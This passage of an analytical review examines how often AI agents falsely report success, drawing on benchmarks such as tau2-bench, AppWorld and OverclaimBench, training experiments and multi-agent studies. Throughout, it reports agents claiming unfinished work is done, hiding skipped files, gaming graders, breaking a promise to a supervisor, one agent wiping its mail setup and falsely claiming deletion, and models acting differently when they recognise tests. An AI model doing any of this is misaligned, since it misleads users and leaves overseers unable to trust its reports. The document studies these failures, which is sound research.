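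The agent's statement about the rollback was a false report of failure. A user who believed it would have given up data that still existed. The statement probably didn't make the agent look good either. This suggests that at least some false reports occur because the model writes what would plausibly be true after a deletion without checking the backups, which is a simpler explanation than a drive to appear successful.

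Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would separate development databases from production ones, improve rollbacks and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. These measures limit the damage an agent can do but do not check whether its statements are true.

### Whether training rewards apparent success

Greenblatt proposes a more general cause. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader such as a set of tests or another language model scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader has access to only part of *S′*, it gives high scores to work that appears successful, and some of that work will be unfinished.

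A small calculation shows how strong this pressure could be. Suppose a grader gives one point for work that it accepts and none for anything else, including an honest admission of failure. If it accepts 20% of false claims, then on tasks the model cannot do, a false claim earns 0.2 points on average and an admission earns nothing. Developers could subtract a penalty *c* for each false claim that the grader detects. If the grader accepts a share *p* of false claims, a false claim earns

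*p* − (1 − *p*)*c*

on average, so admitting failure pays better only if *c* is greater than *p* / (1 − *p*). This is a quarter of a point when the grader accepts 20% of false claims, but 1.5 points when it accepts 60%. False claims should therefore be most common on work that graders find hard to check.

Greenblatt mostly used Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on large, difficult tasks and found that they often skipped the harder parts and then presented the work as complete. In one case, a script for setting up new machines printed errors, and the agent reported that the task was done. When he asked later, the agent readily acknowledged that the script had failed. In another experiment, he set the harness to keep the agent running until it wrote a sentence stating that it had gone through a checklist. The agent sometimes wrote the sentence without going through the checklist.

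These are one user's observations, and Greenblatt says his way of working makes such problems more common. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study prompted by his essay, found severe overselling in 1.8% of real coding sessions. Greenblatt also names other possible causes. A model may not understand that its work is inadequate, or another AI's summary may have misled it. Opus 4.5 often finished just before it ran out of context, the limited amount of text it can take into account, so it may have learned to avoid being cut off. But plain ignorance is a poor explanation for the set-up script, because an agent that admits the failure as soon as someone asks had the information when it wrote the report.

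METR's *Progress Report* (2026) draws on a wider range of evidence. METR, which assesses the risks of advanced AI, had access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task "or appear to do so". It based this partly on incidents that companies had published or reported privately. These incidents can show that the behaviour occurs at several companies, but they can't reliably show how often it occurs.

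None of this shows that training is the cause. Experiments can test this better, and IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes several in which training models to be more capable also taught them to exploit flaws in their tasks. The models also used these exploits on new tasks.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers used training because a capable model might disbelieve the same claims in a prompt or recognise a test.

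Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that they needed to complete their task. The researchers ran the experiment on two checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model from different points in its training. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
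| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later model's honesty depended much more on its beliefs about the grader than the earlier model's did. The pattern was similar in a test where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports, which is closer to falsely reporting success. The checkpoints came from a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training, so the percentages do not apply to any model the public has used. The experiment supports one step of Greenblatt's argument, that reinforcement learning can make a model respond more to the grader at the expense of what its developers want.

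A model can also learn to game a grader without having any beliefs about the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter article on the same work, gives the example of a model that always marks difficult tests as "skip". If this raised its score in training, the model may simply have acquired the habit.

*Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this explanation to Greenblatt's cases. The post argues that the overselling resembles a reflex, because Opus models carried on after the user explained that it was unwelcome. A model trying to please its user should have stopped. Greenblatt similarly suspects a jumble of habits that did well in training, and he sees no sign of deliberate sabotage. The habit explanation fits the evidence on released models better, although training is still the likely source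 of the habit.

A version of Højmark and colleagues' experiment could test this directly on closing messages. Researchers would train one copy of a model to believe that graders inspect the finished files and another to believe that graders read only the report, then count how often each copy claims that unfinished work is done. If both copies made false claims equally often, the claims would look like a habit, and checking the files should still catch them. If the copy that expected an inspection made far fewer false claims, it might report accurately only while it believed that someone was inspecting the files.

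## How often agents report success falsely

Published rates of false or misleading reports by AI agents range from about 0.2% to more than 90%. Most of these figures can be right at the same time, because the researchers gave agents different tasks, used different evidence of what had happened and calculated the rates from different totals.

### Customer service, checked against the final state

Advani collected 9,876 runs from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. A language model plays the customer. When the conversation ends, a program compares the final state of the simulated world with the state the task required. Nothing the agent wrote to the customer affects this comparison.

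The agents came from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They completed 8,146 tasks and failed 1,730. Advani searched the closing message of each failed task for set phrases to find out what the agent had told the customer. Phrases such as "successfully" or "has been processed" counted as a claim of success, while "I cannot" or an offer to transfer the customer to a human counted as an admission of failure. Messages that contained both or neither counted as unclear. Advani found 616 false claims of success, 753 admissions and 361 unclear messages.

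| Tasks | Runs | Failed runs | False successes as a share of failed runs | False successes as a share of completion claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 11% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 12% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 7% |

The last column assumes that every successful run also ended with a claim of completion. For all tasks together, the sum is

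616 / (616 + 8,146) = 7.0%.

For the airline, about 177 of the 393 failures (45%) involved false claims of success. Those 177 make up 11% of the 1,581 runs that either succeeded (1,404) or falsely claimed success. Telecom had 15 false claims and 3,608 successes, so the equivalent share is 0.4%.

A developer who wants to know how an agent behaves after a failure needs the share of failed runs. A customer can't use that figure, because the customer does not know whether the agent failed. Someone who has just read that a refund is on its way wants to know how often such messages are false, which is the share of completion claims. If an agent fails a share *f* of its tasks and claims success after a share *q* of those failures, the false share of its claims is

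*fq* / (*fq* + 1 − *f*).

If an agent claims success after half its failures, about 5% of its success claims will be false when it fails one task in ten, and 67% when it fails eight in ten. It misreports the same share of failures on the harder tasks, but has fewer real successes to report.

In the airline tasks, the risk of failure was lower when the agent claimed completion, but only by half (11%, down from 22%). In telecom, it was 0.4%, down from 11%.

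The 7% figure could be too low. It would rise to 11% if all 361 unclear messages were false claims, and it would also rise if some successful runs ended without a claim. But the phrase search can also overcount false claims. Suppose an agent should have cancelled two orders but cancelled only one, and truthfully reported that cancellation. It would fail the task, and the search would count a false claim because the message contains "has been cancelled". A human check of 200 runs confirmed 92 of the 100 that the search had labelled as false successes, so such mistakes probably change the rates by a few points at most.

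### Differences between models and between tasks

Among the eight model families, the share of failures that ended in a false success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. The two Claude models were at 30% to 35%. These shares combine all three kinds of task, so a model that failed mostly on telecom tasks would seem less prone to false success than one that failed mostly on airline tasks. But the mix of tasks can't explain the 79% rate, because retail, which had the highest average, was at only 47%.

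The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In the reasoning Advani inspected, the model argued that the requested action should have worked. It then told the customer that the action had worked, without checking the records. Its reasoning in these cases averaged 1,274 characters, compared with 486 for the other models. One model is too few to show that reasoning makes false reports more common, but extra reasoning clearly does not replace a read-back.

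Telecom was the only domain where the simulated customer could also see and change part of the system, so a customer whose phone still had no connection could object as soon as the agent reported that it worked. Advani considers the low rate of false success consistent with this explanation, but warns that a single domain with only 15 false successes is too little evidence to separate the effect of this feature from that of telecom's other differences.

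Agents falsely reported success in 15 of 442 failures, which is a low rate. But no comparison had agents attempt the same tasks with and without a customer who could check the result, so it is unclear whether such customers kept the rate low. In telecom, 79% of failures ended in an admission or a handover, but company rules that send difficult cases to a human could also have produced this pattern.

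### Agents that file their own status

Advani avoided interpreting phrases altogether by using AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks in simulated email, payment, music and shopping apps. These agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" into a database field, and separate tests check whether the apps are in the right state.

Two of the four agent designs in the data wrote "success" whenever they finished, whatever the result. Advani excluded these and examined the other two, which sometimes wrote "fail". Those two reported "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of their 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status.

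The rate depends on which runs are included. Another 1,042 runs by the same two designs ended with no status. Advani says the agents in such runs stopped midway. If all of these runs failed, false success would make up 49% of failed runs instead of 76%.

The two AppWorld designs wrote "success" in the status field 2,014 times, but the task had failed in 1,425 of those runs, so 71% of their completion claims were false. That share is ten times as high as in tau2-bench's customer service tasks, mainly because the AppWorld agents failed most of their tasks. As a share of failed runs, false success reports were about twice as common in AppWorld as in tau2-bench. The AppWorld agents ran on much older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the 71% is a poor guide to current agents.

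Agents reported success in 88% of their failures on the easiest tasks and 70% on the hardest. False success was also more common in the music app (94.5%) than in the shopping app (65.2%). Advani suggests that a failure is harder to hide when the task requires a concrete change such as placing an order.

### Reviews that left files unread

A program can check the record of a refund or an order, but a review leaves only a report, and a reader may not be able to tell how many of the files the reviewer opened. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) therefore compared agents' reports with their transcripts in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. Their test, OverclaimBench, measures overclaims, which are reports of work that the transcript shows the agent did not do.

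The researchers gave 12 models five review tasks, 20 times each. The agents had to plan a software team's work from its backlog, check a collection of mathematical proofs, audit the security of a billing service, review an infrastructure configuration and decide whether a payments service was ready to ship. All the files fitted within each model's context, and all the tools worked. In the prompt, the researchers asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review. The commercial models ran in their developers' own command-line products, such as Claude Code. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

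A file counted as touched if the agent's tools had returned at least one line that appeared in no other file. A single search result was enough, but seeing the file's name in a list was not. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged what the agent's report claimed, given the report and a list of which files were touched and untouched.

In 774 runs, or 67.9%, the agent left at least one file untouched. Smyth and colleagues call an incomplete run misleading if the agent claimed a complete review or didn't mention the untouched files. By this standard, 80.4% of the incomplete runs were misleading.

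| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files untouched and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Left files untouched and did not mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Left files untouched and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

Of 775 claims of a complete review, 409 (53%) were false, assuming that every agent that touched all the files made that claim. The claim was also nearly useless as a guide to how much an agent had read, since agents that had read less than a tenth of the material made it about as often as those that had read nearly all of it.

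Some misleading reports falsely claimed a complete review, while others omitted that files had been skipped. When Claude Opus 5 skipped files, it falsely reported a complete review in 59% of cases and disclosed the gap in the rest. Grok-4.6 made that false claim in only 10% of its incomplete reviews but did not mention the skipped files in another 66%. It would look like the most honest of the 12 models if only explicit false claims were counted, although 76% of its incomplete reviews were misleading. GPT-5.6-luna had the highest misleading rate, at 96%.

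The researchers had planted one to four defects in each set of files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full and only 1.8% of the others, so the false claim itself did not cause the misses. Agents that admitted they had not reviewed everything missed even more defects, partly because many of them were reviewing proofs, where the defects were hard to spot. But their users knew that the remaining files still needed review.

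The results are lenient because a file counts as touched even if the agent reads only part of it. Among runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines, so some agents in the top row of the table may also have exaggerated. The choice of tasks has the opposite effect. Smyth and colleagues made the reviews large and scattered the evidence because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. The rates therefore describe five long and tedious reviews, and an agent asked to check three short files would probably do much better.

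### Business tasks repeated twenty times

The formula for false claims uses the failure rate, which is hard to estimate from a single attempt at each task. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave agents 507 business tasks and ran each one 20 times. The tasks cover retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at an online bank and a consulting firm.

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* explains the test with a hotel booking. A guest asks for a quiet room, and the agent finds the reservation and replies that it has added the request. But the special requests field is still empty, as the guest discovers at check-in. A run passes only if the request is in the booking and the support ticket is closed with the right resolution. The test compares the final records with the expected ones, so an agent may take any route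 to the result, but it fails if it changes something it should have left alone. In 30 of the tasks, a language model also checks the agent's final reply, for example to see whether it warns that the hotel can't guarantee a quiet room.

The table shows the results for four models. The last column is the third column divided by the second. It gives the probability that all 20 runs of a task passed if one run has passed, which a buyer might want to know after a demonstration.

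| Model | Runs that passed | Tasks that passed all 20 times | Chance that all 20 passed, given one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25.2% | 39% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 31% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 21% |

People treat a successful trial as a signal that they can trust an agent with a task. A success is fairly good evidence that Claude Opus 5 is reliable on that task, but much weaker evidence for GPT-5.4, which passes almost as many runs, because its successes are spread over tasks that it sometimes fails. GPT-5.4 passed 91% of the tasks at least once, so it is capable of most of them.

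These are failure rates, and the agents may have admitted many of the failures. At a one-in-three failure rate, about 18% of Claude Opus 5's completion claims would be false if it claimed success after 45% of its failures, as agents did in Advani's airline tasks. The 45% comes from other models and tasks, so the 18% is only illustrative.

Li and colleagues also sorted the failed runs by what went wrong. On average across models, 79.9% involved a tool error or a failed lookup that the agent did not recover from, and in some of those runs the agent carried on as if the action had worked. In another 10.3%, a tool changed a record as instructed but the result was wrong, for instance because the agent had updated the wrong customer's record. A monitor that checked only for failed tool calls would miss these cases, which made up 1.9% of failures for GPT-6 Astra and 27.8% for o3-pro.

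As with tau2-bench, the customers are language models, and if one invents a detail, an agent can fail without making a mistake. Small differences between models may also be unreliable. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 37.9% of runs in Microsoft's published results and 32.1% in those of Li and colleagues, although both used 507 tasks and ran each one 20 times. Checking against a fixed expected state can also mark a good solution as a failure, as happened when Opus 4.5 found a loophole in a flight-booking test.

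### What developers objected to in real sessions

Logs of real work avoid the artificial tasks and customers, but they usually contain no independent record of the outcome. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used developers' reactions instead. They analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects whose developers had published their conversations with coding agents. They used GPT-5.4 to search the logs for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done.

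It found 16,118 such episodes and classed 22.58% of them as inaccurate self-reporting. In a typical case, an agent reports that a deployment or test succeeded, and the developer's next message shows that it did not.

This figure, more than a fifth, is a share of objections, not of sessions. It corresponds to about 3,640 episodes, or roughly one for every six sessions. Since one session can contain several episodes, at most 18% of sessions had a false report that the developer challenged. The study prompted by Greenblatt's essay found severe overselling in only 1.8% of sessions, and its stricter definition could explain much of the difference.

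The count includes only reports that a developer objected to, so it misses false reports that the developer believed and those where the developer fixed the problem without comment. The airline passenger waiting for a refund would not appear in such data until they complained. Developers can also object to correct reports, but the missing cases are probably the bigger problem, because the most convincing false reports are the least likely to draw an objection.

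The comparison between tools also depends on the denominator. Inaccurate reports made up 26.7% of the episodes in which developers objected to command-line agents, and 20.4% for agents inside a code editor. But developers objected to command-line agents much less often, with 0.051 episodes per user message compared with 0.132 for editor agents. Multiplying the two figures gives roughly 1.4 challenged reports per 100 messages for command-line agents and 2.7 for editor agents. This comparison still isn't quite fair, because people tend to hand over more work in a single message to a command-line agent.

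Between February 2025 and April 2026, objections became less frequent overall, but a growing share of them concerned inaccurate reports. This can happen without false reports becoming more common, if agents improved faster at writing code than at reporting accurately. The growth in share was statistically significant for all sessions together, but not for command-line sessions or editor sessions separately. Part of the growth may have occurred because more of the later sessions came from command-line agents, for which a higher share of objections concern inaccurate reports.

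The classification depends on GPT-5.4, and a second pass by the same model rejected nearly half of the episodes it had first extracted. Two people reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% genuine. On a sample of 100, the model's label for the type of problem matched the experts' label 84% of the time.

### Developers' figures for their own models

AI companies can examine far more runs than outside researchers can, including runs from training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports how often a model's final account of its work contradicted what it had done. In training environments that earlier models had also used, an automated classifier flagged this in 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's episodes, compared with 0.59% for Opus 4.6 and 0.46% for Sonnet 4.6.

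Anthropic's classifier flagged 0.20% of episodes across the whole training mix of Claude Fable 5, an earlier model. In OverclaimBench, the same model falsely claimed to have done a complete review in 39 of 100 runs, a rate nearly 200 times as high.

The two results are compatible. Anthropic designed the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, so it misses an unknown number of less obvious ones. Anthropic's rate is also a share of all training episodes, including those in which the model did the work and had no reason to misreport it. OverclaimBench, by contrast, consists of tasks on which agents tend to cut corners. The rate users encounter is therefore probably higher than one false report in 500, though for small bug fixes it is probably lower than two in five. The decline from older to newer models is more informative than the rate itself, although the classifier can't show whether less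 obvious false reports declined too.

Anthropic's own figures for Sonnet 4.6 show the same effect. *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's June system card by the vendor Digital Applied, reports that Anthropic found a rate of dishonest code summaries of 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6 and 4.6% for the new model. Yet the training classifier flagged Sonnet 4.6 in fewer than one episode in 200. The 65.2% rate probably comes from a test that gives the model something to hide.

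OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic, as Smyth and colleagues note. OpenAI had already tried to reduce the problem after it attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It trained on impossible tasks and rewarded the model for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. One possible reason is that the reviews were feasible, and training a model to admit when it cannot do a task may not teach it to admit when it stopped early.

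Anthropic also measures false completion claims in a behavioural audit. One model runs another through about 4,100 simulated sessions, and a judge model scores the transcripts. Mythos 5.1 made fewer of these claims than earlier models. Anthropic cautions that the scores depend on its choice of scenarios and are mainly useful for comparing models.

Even those comparisons become harder if models recognise the audit as a test. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's own analysis of its models' internal states, which found that awareness of a test had shaped a choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts for the newer Mythos 5.2 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. A model that reports more carefully when it suspects a test would score better in the audit than its behaviour in use warrants. cheema argues that Anthropic has given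 little indication of how large the effect of evaluation awareness is, or even of its direction.

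## What more steps and hand-offs add

Most of the failure rates so far describe whole tasks. An agent may take dozens of steps to finish one, and a silent failure at any step can spoil the result. Long tasks also involve more hand-offs, where one step or one agent relies on another's account of what happened.

### How small risks add up

Suppose each of *n* steps in a task fails silently with probability *e*, and checks catch and repair a share *d* of these failures. Each step then leaves a hidden failure with probability *e*(1 − *d*). The task is free of hidden failures only if every step avoids one, so the chance of at least one is

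1 − (1 − *e*(1 − *d*))ⁿ.

The table shows the results for steps that fail 2% of the time.

| Steps | Without checks | With checks that catch 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 1% |
| 20 | 33% | 4% |
| 50 | 64% | 10% |
| 200 | 98% | 33% |

If checks catch 90% of failures, an agent can take 200 steps at the same risk as 20 unchecked steps. The checks would have to catch about 95% of failures to keep the risk at 5% over 50 steps.

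The formula assumes that every step is equally risky, that repairs always work and that nothing later in the task undoes a failure. It also treats every failure as harmful. If an agent runs 30 web searches and one returns nothing without reporting an error, the answer may still be right, so *n* should include only the steps that the result depends on.

The least realistic assumption is that failures are independent. An agent that opens the wrong customer's record at the start will probably get every later step wrong too. In the extreme case, all 20 steps fail in the same 2% of runs, so the chance of a hidden failure is 2% instead of 33%. For a given average error rate, this kind of dependence means that fewer runs fail, but each failed run contains more errors.

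Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, measured how strongly errors cluster, using agent runs in which every step was labeled correct or incorrect. In coding tasks, 3.0% of steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps after a wrong one. In command-line tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. If the coding rates held throughout a run, about 4.8% of all steps would be wrong. Coding runs averaged 28 steps. At that length, 75% of runs would contain at least one error if errors were independent, compared with 57% if they clustered as measured.

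Many of these mistakes produced a visible error, so the percentages are not values of *e*. Some of the clustering probably occurs because an agent makes mistakes throughout a task that is too hard for it. In these figures, that looks the same as one mistake causing the next.

### A purchase in five steps

The formula also doesn't account for failures that carry over into later steps. In this invented example, a guess made in one step is used as fact in the next. An office manager asks an agent to order 40 air filters for the building's V22 ventilation units, to arrive before an inspection on the 20th. The agent divides the work among subagents.

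| Step | What the agent had to go on | What it passed on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A subagent looks up the filter size | The manual for an older model, the V20. The V22 manual would not open. | "592 × 287 mm according to the V20 manual. I couldn't open the V22 manual, but the size is probably the same." |
| 2. The main agent writes a plan | The subagent's report | "Filter size: 592 × 287 mm (confirmed)" |
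| 3. A subagent looks for a supplier | The plan | "In stock, delivery on the 18th" |
| 4. A subagent places the order | The plan and the supplier's page | An order number |
| 5. The main agent reports to the manager | The plan and the order number | "I've ordered 40 filters for your V22 units. They will arrive on the 18th." |

The filters arrive on the 18th and do not fit, because the V22 takes a larger size.

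No tool in this chain returned a false response, and the subagent that looked up the size reported that it was uncertain. In step 2, the main agent shortened that report to a size and the word "confirmed", leaving out the uncertainty and the evidence for the size. Some shortening is unavoidable, because a model's context is limited and a plan can't contain everything that each subagent read.

The subagents that handled the later steps assumed the size was correct. One looked for a supplier of filters in that size, and another placed the order. A read-back of the order would also have passed, because it would have compared the order with the plan. To find the mistake, an agent would have needed evidence from outside the plan, such as the label on an old filter.

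Suppose neighbouring models take the same filter four times in five. The report in step 1 then described a 20% risk that the filters would not fit. No later step produced evidence about the size, so the risk was still 20% when the main agent wrote its closing message. The manager could not have guessed this from that message.

The mistake is also hard to trace. Anyone investigating will start with the order, which matches the supplier's page and the plan. The only sign of trouble is half a sentence in a report from several steps earlier. If the subagent had left that out, only its own transcript would show that the V22 manual had not opened.

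### Reports of progress during a task

A long task needs success signals before it ends. A harness may use them to decide whether the agent should continue, and another agent may be waiting for one before starting its part. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) tested how accurate these signals are. In one run, a model called the command to end the task when the connection it was repairing had a speed of 27.5 Mbps, although the task required at least 200 Mbps.

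The main test used the telecom tasks from tau2-bench with an added rule that each message to the customer had to end with one of four tags. The tags meant that the agent needed more information, was ready to act, had changed something but not finished, or had finished. Before reading the model's tag, a program worked out the correct one by replaying the conversation up to that message in a fresh copy of the simulated world and checking its state. The state is the same whether the agent still needs information or is ready to act, so either tag counted as correct before the agent had changed anything.

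Four of the twelve models usually left the tag out. The table shows how often some of the others chose the right one.

| Model | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 | 91–99% | 6–12% | 87–89% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |

GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-6 Astra wrapped replies in an extra layer of formatting, which the researchers removed before computing these figures. A program that strictly followed the original rule would have accepted none of GPT-6 Astra's tags.

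GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 tagged the stage of a task accurately at the start and end but were nearly always wrong in between. Among the five models that did worst mid-task, 82% to 90% of the wrong tags named a stage that the agent had already passed, and the rest marked completion too early. An outdated tag can also do damage, because a harness that reads "ready to act" after a payment has gone through may send the payment again.

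The newest models show a different pattern. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 were all more accurate in the middle of a task than after completing one. GPT-6 Astra was right every time mid-task but less than half the time at the end. When these three models were wrong at the end, they always named an earlier stage. Many of these reports came before the customer had indicated that the problem was solved, which is arguably just caution, and a late report of completion usually only causes a delay. The researchers ran all three models with little or no reasoning, so the figures may not hold at normal settings.

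Models falsely reported completion much more often when another system was responsible for part of the task. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues used scripted tasks with two steps, such as moving a meeting and then notifying the participants. They asked nine models for a progress report after only the first step had succeeded. The models falsely reported completion 6.2% of the time. The researchers then removed the tool for the second step and added a note that another system would handle it. The rate of false reports rose to 64.4%, although the second step was still undone in every case. The rate increased for all nine models, by between 9 and 88 percentage points.

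The experiment can't rule out that a model that wrote "completed" meant only that it had nothing left to do itself. But the harness receives the same word either way. If the other system also assumes the task is finished, nobody notifies the participants, much as each officer on the Herald of Free Enterprise could assume somebody else had closed the doors. A follow-up experiment with eight models varied the two changes separately, and each tended to increase false completion. Most of the models in these experiments were older or smaller, and none was GPT-6 Astra.

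When six models that had wrongly reported completion were asked which stage the task had reached, they repeated the mistake in all 820 replies. Greenblatt's agents, by contrast, admitted their unfinished work when he asked about it. His questions were specific, which may have made them harder to answer wrongly, but the tasks were so different that the wording may not be the reason.

In another test, with eight models, the harness ended the session if a model reported completion or left out its tag. Missing tags ended 22.7% of runs early, while premature reports of completion ended only 1.6%. Wang and colleagues also tried a harness that ignored the tags and worked out the stage from the system's state. This prevented both problems, but the share of completed tasks stayed at 40.8% until the harness also authorised the models to go ahead with default values, when it rose to 81.1%. Many runs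 had stalled because the model was waiting for an instruction, which a better progress signal can't fix.

### When subagents do the reading

Smyth and colleagues tested delegation with the same five file reviews they used to measure overclaims. They ran six models 1,200 times. In half of the runs, they prompted the agent to use subagents for substantial parts of the work and combine their findings itself, and in the other half to do everything alone. Files that only a subagent read also counted as touched.

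| | No subagents | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Incomplete reviews that claimed to be complete | 207 | 98 |
| Incomplete reviews that did not mention the gap | 69 | 85 |
| Incomplete reviews that admitted the gap | 66 | 12 |

Delegation clearly produced better reviews. It also made reports with no admitted gaps more trustworthy. When agents worked alone, 276 of 534 such reports (52%) came from incomplete reviews, compared with 183 of 588 (31%) when subagents did part of the reading.

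But when a gap remained, the models rarely told the user. With subagents, the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Claude Fable 5 admitted 20 of its 57 gaps when it worked alone and none of its 22 when it delegated. The GPT models' share could not rise much because it was already over 90% without subagents.

An agent that reads files itself has a record of every file it opened. A main agent that delegates may have only its subagents' reports, and if those leave out the skipped files, it can't disclose them. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". The researchers judged only the final review, so the experiment does not show where the information was lost. A subagent may have hidden that it skipped files, or the main agent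 may have dropped that information, as in the filter purchase.

The increase in the misleading share may also exaggerate the change in honesty. Subagents closed many gaps, and the ones that remained may have been harder to notice. Comparing each subagent's report with the final review would show how many admissions the main agent received and left out.

### Claims that pass from agent to agent

Agents that work for different people also pass claims to each other, often with no main agent to compare those claims. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave a group of agents email accounts, a chat server and control of their own virtual machines. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail.

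One researcher emailed an invented password to an agent called Ash, asked it to keep the password secret and later asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. It eventually wiped the email setup on its own machine, which also cut off its access to the account, and claimed that the secret was gone. Ash's owner opened the mailbox on the email provider's website and found the message still there.

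The next day Ash gave its account of the episode on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in a post that included the phrase "Nuclear options work". Another agent added Ash to a list of offenders for having "accessed and deleted confidential information". Two public records then described a deletion that never happened. Anyone who found both might have taken them as independent confirmation, although the second was probably based on the first.

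Two agents in the same study also treated each other's agreement as evidence. A researcher emailed them in their owner's name and warned that an impostor had taken over the owner's chat account. Both agents dismissed the email, asked over chat whether the real owner was using the account, accepted the answer and congratulated each other on catching the trick. They were right that the email was fake, but an impostor would also have said yes, so the answer was no evidence of who controlled the account. The second agent's agreement added no evidence either, because it relied on the same answer.

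Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, and they don't report how often. Ash ran on Kimi K2.5, and the two agents that received the email ran on Claude Opus 4.6, so newer models might do better.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined runs of seven widely used multi-agent systems and identified 14 kinds of failure, grouped into faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and weak verification of the result. For example, an agent may withhold information that another one needs, end the task early, or check the result only superficially. The models date from the time of GPT-4o, so the failure frequencies are weak evidence about current systems, but researchers still use the categories.

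*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies them to teams of agents that had to produce a probability. In one case, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones settled on a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence. The filter purchase failed in the same way, except that the unchecked detail was a size. In another case, the agents criticised each other's answers, and the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. Adding more agents to review a claim can therefore also remove evidence against it.

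The systems that Cemri and colleagues studied had a shared workspace, so an agent that doubted a claim could at least open the same files. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that keep their information private and answer to different people. Its list includes "delegation without integration", which occurs in both settings, and "scope distortion", which it describes as a more serious problem when agents can't see each other's information. If the filter sizes had come from a manufacturer's agent, for instance, the office's agent could not have looked at what that agent had read.

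These classifications help describe failures but are less useful for predicting them. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tracks how communication failures spread over several rounds of discussion and proposes using them as early warnings. However, it studies only discussions that ended in a wrong answer. If agents drop evidence just as often in discussions that reach the right answer, a monitor for dropped evidence will raise many false alarms.

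### Finding where a failure began

Once a hidden failure is discovered, someone has to find the step that caused it. Rahman and colleagues collected 2,518 runs from coding, command-line and scientific tasks, and two people looked for the first mistake in each. A decision counted as a mistake only if it was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time and led away from any solution.

By this definition, the first mistake in the filter purchase is the word "confirmed" in step 2. Placing the order was not a mistake, because the subagent had no reason to doubt the size. Similarly, in 84.1% of the real coding and command-line runs that failed, the last step was correct when judged on its own, so a reviewer who checked only that step would miss the earlier mistake.

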